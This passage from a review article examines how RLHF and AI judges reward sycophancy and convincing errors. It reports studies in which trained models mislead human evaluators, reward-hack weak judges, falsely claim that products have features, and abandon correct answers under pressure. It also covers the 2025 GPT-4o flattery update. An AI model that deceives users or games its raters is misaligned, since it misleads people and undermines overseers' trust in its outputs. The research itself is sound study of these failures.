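Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than LMArena, where voters favoured agreement most on invalid moral claims. The overall figures look small partly because the two responses in many pairs were equally agreeable. When the responses differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, close to the 60:40 preference in the lighthouse example. Other qualities of the agreeable responses may explain some of that lead, and the researchers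 did not train a model on the data to see what it would learn.

### Corrections against well-written flattery

Sharma and colleagues also compared sycophantic replies directly with truthful ones. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Each prompt had one reply that agreed with the user, one that only said the claim seemed wrong, and one that explained why it was wrong.

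The reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison is lopsided, because the correction was one short sentence and the agreeing reply was a full paragraph of argument. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

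Five crowdworkers judged each pair. They also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not necessarily hold the mistaken belief themselves, so their errors show how hard it is to recognise a false argument without checking it. This is a different problem from preferring answers that agree with you.

The replies that agreed with the misconceptions were unusually persuasive. Sharma and colleagues had instructed a model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 replies for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment shows that people and reward models can fail to reject such replies, but ordinary training may never produce them.

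### Mixed effects of optimisation

To see what optimisation does, Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is giving a text a better review when the user says they like it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to fit the user's suggestion.
- Mimicry is repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports that answer sycophancy and mimicry fell when the Claude 2 reward model selected the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model (best-of-N selection). But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 with the same reward model, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose. In an older 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose and mimicry showed no clear trend.

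Given Shapira and colleagues' theorem, mixed results are expected, because the direction of the change depends on which responses the starting model already gives. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. But if the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it.

In a further test, the amount of sycophancy depended heavily on which judge picked the response. The researchers instructed a model to defend the hardest misconceptions and drew 4,096 responses for each. The Claude 2 reward model gave its top score to a sycophantic response for about 75% of the misconceptions. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful response would still have picked a sycophantic one for about 25%, presumably because none of the responses in those samples was truthful. For roughly half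 of the misconceptions, then, a truthful response was available but did not get the top score. The reward model selected fewer sycophantic responses when the researchers added a request for truthful answers before the conversation.

### Errors that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot, without instructing the model to deceive. They used two tasks whose correct answers they could check:

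- In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice.
- In the programming task, it had to write a Python program that passed a set of tests, 34 on average.

For the reading task, they trained Llama 2 7B against two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general LMArena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts than full correctness did (0.59 versus 0.49).

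Human evaluators then judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced an output before or after training. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Measure | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
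|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise of 18 to 24 points reflects more convincing errors. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They still used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless.

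Evaluators' written reasons help explain the result. Before training, the reading model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could contradict themselves. After training, it gave plausible statistics and consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. This resembles Hosking and colleagues' earlier finding that assertive wording hides errors, but here training produced the change.

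As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the same starting models for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and people's approval of wrong answers increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The effect therefore seems to come from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing text

The reading experiment had a serious limitation that the paper did not discuss. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model received the story it was scoring arguments about, so each could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

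The language model saw only the opening of each passage, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages lacked enough information to answer the question. When they re-ran the original code, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A table in the original paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without a passage, but it also lists the language model's inputs without one, so readers could not have worked out what each model received.

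The critics first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full text, which was too long for Llama 2, so they used the newer Llama 3.1 8B as the language model. They also had the language model reason before answering and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%, and the reward also rose.

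To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but removed the text they had restored. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the text was necessary for the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so some of the original pattern must have depended on the older model or how the researchers prompted it. The critics count only falling accuracy as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the score). By that definition, a model that gains reward while its accuracy stays at chance is not reward hacking, although it would still fit the original claim that approval can rise without accuracy.

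Chandna and colleagues repeated only the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. Their model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether people would find those wrong answers more convincing than before. They showed that accuracy can rise, but did not measure the share of wrong answers approved, which is also part of the approval formula. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback, as with a 2025 update to GPT-4o. They object that the original experiment does not show how often this happens in standard RLHF.

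In a reply in the online version of the critique, the original authors defend the missing text as part of the design. They argue that real raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. They add that common training software shortens long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on full texts. They also stress that they never rewarded deception directly or gave the model examples of it.

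The argument about raters is reasonable, and the lighthouse rater is in much the same position. The critics respond that human judges in an earlier study who also lacked the story at least had a tool that verified quotations, and some heard arguments from both sides. The reply is less convincing about the language model's own input, because a developer who wants accurate answers about a passage would normally give the model the passage. The reading experiment is better evidence about questions that neither the model nor the judge can settle, such as an obscure date, but even there the model had no option to abstain.

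The critique applies less to the programming result. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward in the programming experiment was weak for a different reason, because a wrong program can pass two easy tests.

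### When the model knows and the judge does not

The reading experiment hid the text from both models, so it can't show which omission caused the damage. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the two omissions in *RLHS*, using a simulated shop where they trained chatbots to advise customers on three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, with a few entries marked as unspecified, while the customer had to ask the chatbot. A larger language model played the customers, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers varied only whether the simulated customer judged the conversations before or after learning what the purchase was like.

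When customers judged the chatbot immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. When customers judged after a simulated outcome, satisfaction and real value both rose. A model that did not see the sales conversation generated the outcome, so the chatbot could gain nothing by raising false expectations. In a separate study with human participants, the chatbot trained on these delayed judgements also did better on both measures.

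*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, measured the false claims more precisely. It used 3,600 shopping scenarios that controlled what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B said that the product had the feature, before and after training on immediate verdicts.

| What the chatbot's information said | Before | After |
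|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row the chatbot had the correct information and usually contradicted it, so ignorance can't explain the false claims. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After training, its claims matched those beliefs less closely, and the beliefs had changed less than the claims. This is stronger evidence than the reading experiment that using a judge who can't check the claims is enough to produce convincing errors. But the training used simulated customers, small models and a narrow task in which a false claim was an easy way to please the customer.

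Training for persuasion may also damage a model's judgement. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and rewarded a model only for persuading its audience. The model learned misleading shortcuts, and the training could weaken its ability to detect fabricated claims. Showing the model examples of honest persuasion beforehand gave only brittle protection.

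### AI judges without the answer

An AI judge, like a hurried rater, can approve wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of a judge that had no reference answers. Accuracy stayed at about 20%, but the judge's approval rate was 74 points higher, so it must have accepted more than nine in ten of the wrong answers. This gap did not develop when the researchers instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. They also point out that the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small for a model that is usually right.

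Making the judge stricter reduces convincing errors but may produce a model that abstains too much. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges at their default setting rewarded, and so taught, 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. A much stricter setting cut this to about one, but the trained models then withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew per 100 new questions. Using several judges would help only a little, because they tended to reject the same correct answers.

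A critic that points out mistakes could help the judge, but only if the judge accepts the criticism. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well when its reward depended on being right. It improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too unlikely to change its verdict.

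Even a judge that can check an answer may have instructions to value something other than correctness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote a pair of scoring rubrics for each, one rewarding the quality and the other its opposite. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

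The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on rubrics that rewarded these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. Rewarding the quality led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 qualities, and the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. For 20 qualities picked at random, rewarding the quality increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The criterion alone can therefore make a model more sycophantic, though the effect was far smaller than the changes in the shopping experiment.

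Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 finished models, more than twice the difference between the rubrics.

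## Deployed systems and their users

Training experiments mostly use small models and a few dozen judges. A commercial product can reach hundreds of millions of people, and a developer can train the next version on their reactions. But outsiders seldom learn exactly what changed between two versions, so evidence from products is more useful for studying how people respond than for explaining what caused a model's behaviour.

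### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

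OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI presents the dates, the change in behaviour and the new signal as facts, but its explanation is tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part". It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier that week, says less cautiously that the company had focused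 too much on short-term feedback and that this made the model overly supportive.

Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect together, because their effects on the total reward add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 points below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points above. Two changes each move a fifth of the total weight from the first signal to the second. With only one change, the flattering reply still scores 0.16 points lower overall, and ideal training at β = 10 cuts its odds to a fifth, so a developer who tested each change separately would have seen no problem. With both changes, it scores 0.08 points higher, and the same training more than doubles its odds.

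These numbers are invented. OpenAI's account includes no results for versions of the update with one change left out. The rollback removed all the changes together, so it shows that the update caused the problem but not which part did. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without it. The account also doesn't identify the source of the primary reward signal. If that signal relied heavily on paid raters, their judgements had been restraining sycophancy.

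None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Results were generally good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, and in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to these doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

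The A/B test was also a poor check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers and usage patterns, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up had an advantage. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### Users who rate their own conversations

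A thumbs-up rates a single reply, whereas a paid rater's preference comparison weighs replies against each other. Only users who choose to click give this feedback, and they get no instructions on what counts as a good answer. They may also have asked about their own plan, essay or marriage, which gives them much more reason than a paid rater to like agreement. Their one advantage is that they can find out whether the advice worked, but only if they wait before clicking.

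Votes on LMArena fall between the two. Voters bring their own prompts and see an alternative answer, but they follow no detailed instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these voters favoured agreement even with invalid moral claims. They also divided the claims by how much was at stake. The table shows the more agreeable answer's lead in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who judged | Low stakes | High stakes |
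|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors with their own prompts | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters in five countries | +1.0 | +1.8 |

LMArena voters favoured agreement more as the stakes rose, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured it less. This difference is consistent with people wanting support most when the problem is their own, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that answered, so the comparison can't establish the reason. It does show that developers can't assume users and paid raters would teach a model the same thing about agreement.

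### A model tuned for votes

Developers also use public votes to advertise their models. When Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a score of 1417 on LMArena in its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. That score belonged to an "experimental chat version". *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* (Tsai, 2025) quotes reporting that Meta's fine print described this version as "optimized for conversationality" and that it differed from the version the public could download.

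The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) followed the rankings:

- The experimental version ranked second.
- With the site's correction for style, it ranked fifth.
- The released version, which LMArena added afterwards, ranked 32nd on 12 April.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In these, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often included emoticons. LMArena changed its leaderboard policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often marginal, so a gap of 30 places can overstate the difference in how often people preferred the two versions.

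Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the correction. The site normally estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses with the Bradley–Terry model. The correction adds terms for style:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + c × style difference)

The style difference covers length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, each with its own weight c. For length, the site divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. The site fits these weights and the models' ratings together to estimate how a model would rank if its answers had the same style as its opponents'. When the site first applied the method in 2024, length mattered far more than the other features. GPT-4o-mini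 fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

If a longer answer is better because it explains more, the correction wrongly treats some of its quality as style. It also misses any aspect of style that the site doesn't count. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and tone to the correction, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. With emojis and tone included, the experimental Maverick fell further and Claude 3.7 rose.

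Correcting for length and formatting moved the experimental version of Maverick just three places, so they seem to explain only a small part of its advantage. Its cheerful tone probably explains some of the rest, and it may also have given better answers. Outsiders can't separate these explanations without knowing how Meta trained it.

Selection may also have helped. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before the release, or 43 including those on the site's vision leaderboard. If 27 variants were equally good, chance in the voting would still make the highest score about two standard deviations too high on average. A developer who publishes only the best result is in effect using best-of-N on whole models, with the public's votes as the reward.

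### How agreement affects people's judgement

Higher ratings for agreeable answers matter more if the agreement does harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such agreement affects people in conflict with someone they know. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people who had answered the same questions. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Given statements describing harmful acts,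 such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time.

These rates cover only replies that clearly took a side. On the advice questions, a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model did so, which means a model's endorsement rate across all replies was much lower. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected the posts, although individual readers may well have sided with the writer.

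Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how such replies affect the people who read them. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating after a sycophantic reply minus the average after a critical one.

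| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the source's competence and integrity more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". Neither warm wording nor knowing that an AI had written the reply changed the effect on their judgement, although participants trusted replies less when they knew an AI had written them.

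The live chat was the most realistic of the three experiments and produced the smallest effects. All three compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. They also measured intentions rather than whether anybody later apologised, and all the participants lived in the United States.

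In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy. Each participant stated an initial leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without AI advice. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet among participants who started on opposite sides, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The advice also improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer.

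A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic largely removed this moderating effect, but it did not push people further apart than no chat did. Sycophancy therefore did influence decisions, but the useful information in the advice outweighed it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive people apart. The two studies are compatible, since a chatbot can offer more useful facts about an investment choice than about a quarrel that only one side has described to it.

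The studies' findings seem to differ more on what people like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to explain why. Naveed and Fain tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no instructions and with three alternative sets, which told it to put accuracy first, to be gently supportive or to agree almost regardless of what the user said. About 400 people each discussed policy questions with one of these four versions or used its feedback to revise emails.

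People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated the two sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary model. People apparently dislike being contradicted but gain little from more flattery than current models already provide. Cheng and colleagues compared the two ends of the range from accuracy-first to sycophantic, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared its more sycophantic half. A developer who trains on ratings would then gain little approval by making a model more flattering, but would lose approval by making it less so.

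Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate test questions. The topics participants discussed, such as a four-day working week, had no correct answer, so participants weren't rejecting answers they could have recognised as more accurate. They may have disliked a chatbot that kept pointing out problems in their reasoning.

### What users think a model knows

Users can also misjudge answers that do not flatter them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

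People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. In the lighthouse example, adding a paragraph about the island's shipping trade would make "1861" more believable but no more likely to be true.

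Wording also had a strong effect. People were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that hedges when it should. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to correct the model.

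The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. On easier questions, the same level of trust would have been closer to the models' actual accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest RLHF as one possible cause, since raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has given an answer, it may continue with whatever text best supports it, which could happen without any raters. Their experiments did not test either possibility.

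### From ratings back to training

Together, these findings suggest a loop in which answers that mislead users earn better ratings, and training on those ratings produces more misleading answers. The evidence is stronger for one step than for the other.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models give flattering or overconfident answers | Tests of released models | Measured |
| These answers distort users' judgement | Cheng and colleagues; Steyvers and colleagues | Measured in experiments |
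| Users rate them higher | Cheng and colleagues | Measured for flattery, in experiments |
| Developers train on users' ratings | OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update | Confirmed by the developer |
| This training makes the next version worse | The GPT-4o update | Inferred for products |

For overconfidence, the third step needs evidence beyond the study by Steyvers and colleagues, which asked people whether they believed an answer, not whether they liked it. The link to ratings comes from the audits and rater studies in which people marked down hedged answers.

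Real conversations provide some support for the third step. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might be giving up their own judgement. In some, the model endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote personal messages that the user appeared to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with stronger signs of this. This is a correlation, and those users may have differed from others in how readily they gave approval.

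The last step is the hardest to establish. No published study follows a product from users' ratings through retraining to changed behaviour while holding the rest of the training fixed. Experiments with simulated shoppers show that training on immediate satisfaction can teach a small model to make false claims. Cheng and colleagues write that optimising for immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement, but they infer this from users' preferences.

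If nothing counteracted the loop, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear increase over time. Either the loop is weak or developers have been counteracting it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update.

### Current models

In 2026 Anthropic measured sycophancy in 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. According to the results quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of the conversations included sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

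The 9% is not comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts. Their test included only users who were in the wrong, whereas many people who ask Claude for guidance presumably have reasonable plans that it can honestly support. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. Still, relationships are a common subject of these conversations, and Cheng and colleagues showed that flattery affects people's judgement about them.

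A current model can still abandon correct answers under sustained pressure. Naveed and Fain had GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about common misconceptions, then repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. Its final accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 81.9% when it was instructed to put accuracy first and to change position only for a good reason. The model was the same in both cases, so many of the errors came from how it responded to pressure and not from missing knowledge. A developer could prevent some of these errors by adding such instructions, without collecting new ratings, but the same instructions made people like the model less.

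What a product remembers about its user can also affect how readily it agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when models received a profile of the user or an earlier conversation full of personal details, even when that conversation came from somebody else. A long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced it. Personal context therefore seems to encourage agreement apart from any tailoring to the user. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in GPT-4o.

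Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite ways. SycEval, which measures how readily a model gives in to factual rebuttals, found Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it tested, while ELEPHANT, which looks for undue validation in social situations, found it the least. A developer could therefore reduce one kind of sycophancy while another stayed the same or got worse.

Comparable figures for confident errors in everyday use are scarcer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes several studies of people at work. When consultants in a Harvard study challenged answers they believed were wrong, the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques instead of correcting the answers. In a Yale study, AI-written medical notes often left out important details such as how long a symptom had lasted, yet two thirds of the students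 who used them found them helpful as a first draft. A March 2026 paper found that service workers failed to check AI-generated text mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Users who don't notice an error have no reason to click thumbs-down, so developers can't use that feedback to count such errors or train the model to avoid them.

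## Trials that change who or what does the judging

If judgements shape a model's behaviour, training the same model on the same prompts with a different judge should make it behave differently. When only the judge changes, neither the base model nor the example answers can explain the difference. Movva and colleagues ran a similar trial on reward models by reversing LMArena labels, but a full test has to train the chatbot too. Few such trials change only the judge, because a new judge often comes with new instructions.

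### People and AI models as judges

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), a study by Google researchers, comes close to a direct swap between human and AI judges. The researchers trained some models on comparisons made by people and others on comparisons made by a language model. Human evaluators preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to those of the supervised starting model 71% of the time, and the human-trained model's summaries 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On prompts that invited harmful answers, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-trained model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for the starting model.

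Changing the judge therefore barely affected helpfulness but clearly affected harm. Both results fit the claim, since training with two judges that usually choose the same response will produce much the same behaviour. An AI judge is trained on human writing, and often on human ratings, so it probably shares many of the raters' preferences, including the mistaken ones.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced human judgements only for harm. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using a written principle and rewrote them. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, Anthropic trained it using AI feedback based on such principles for harm and human comparisons for helpfulness. One aim was to eliminate the evasive replies that Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned from human ratings.

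Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harm ratings. The models also tended to explain their objections instead of evading the question. But these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and the raters behind the earlier models were not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of a good refusal, which Anthropic could also have given to human raters.

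### Human judgement in written rules

OpenAI used more detailed rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). When the model should refuse a request outright, a simplified rule gives the top mark of 7 to a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. It deducts a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and gives the lowest mark of 1 to a refusal that includes forbidden content. A language model checks whether simple statements about each response are true, such as "it contains an apology". A fitted formula turns the results into a safety reward, which OpenAI adds to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

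The model trained this way scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding over-refusal. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 91.7, mainly because it refused more harmless requests.

The researchers point out that a developer who uses human raters has to write much the same rules, in the form of instructions for the raters. If the instructions are vague, raters fill the gaps with their own assumptions. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries. A written rule can prevent this, but only if its writer thinks of those users.

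Rules also reflect opinions about what a good answer is. The rule above scores a short refusal highest, whereas OpenAI's later safe-completion training gave curt refusals a low score for helpfulness. Anthropic wanted principles that people could inspect easily and change without collecting new ratings. But one badly worded principle affects every comparison the judge makes under it.

More recent work uses separate criteria for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a checklist for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. A judge model then scored responses against the checklist. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models trained this way scored up to about 30% higher than models trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge. HealthBench also scores responses against checklists, written by doctors,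 so it may favour this kind of training.

Checklists work only as well as their criteria, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed with rubrics that made a small model more sycophantic.

### Exchanging one AI judge for another

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) changed the judge, the form of its score and the criteria in separate training runs. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the response "meaningfully helps cause harm". On other prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal.

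The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with two runs for each kind of reward. The first measure comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the second from OR-Bench-Hard. For the third, an AI judge compared each trained model's answers to ordinary instructions with the starting model's. GPT-4o-mini is a general language model from OpenAI, and WildGuard is an open safety classifier.

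| Judge and score used on harmful prompts | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 29% | – |
| Jev, probability | 4%, 15% | 26%, 16% | 23%, 34% |
| Jev, yes or no | 16%, 17% | 9%, 24% | 28%, 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini, yes or no | 6%, 8% | 30%, 32% | 25%, 33% |
| WildGuard, probability | 4%, 6% | 59%, 20% | 40%, 45% |
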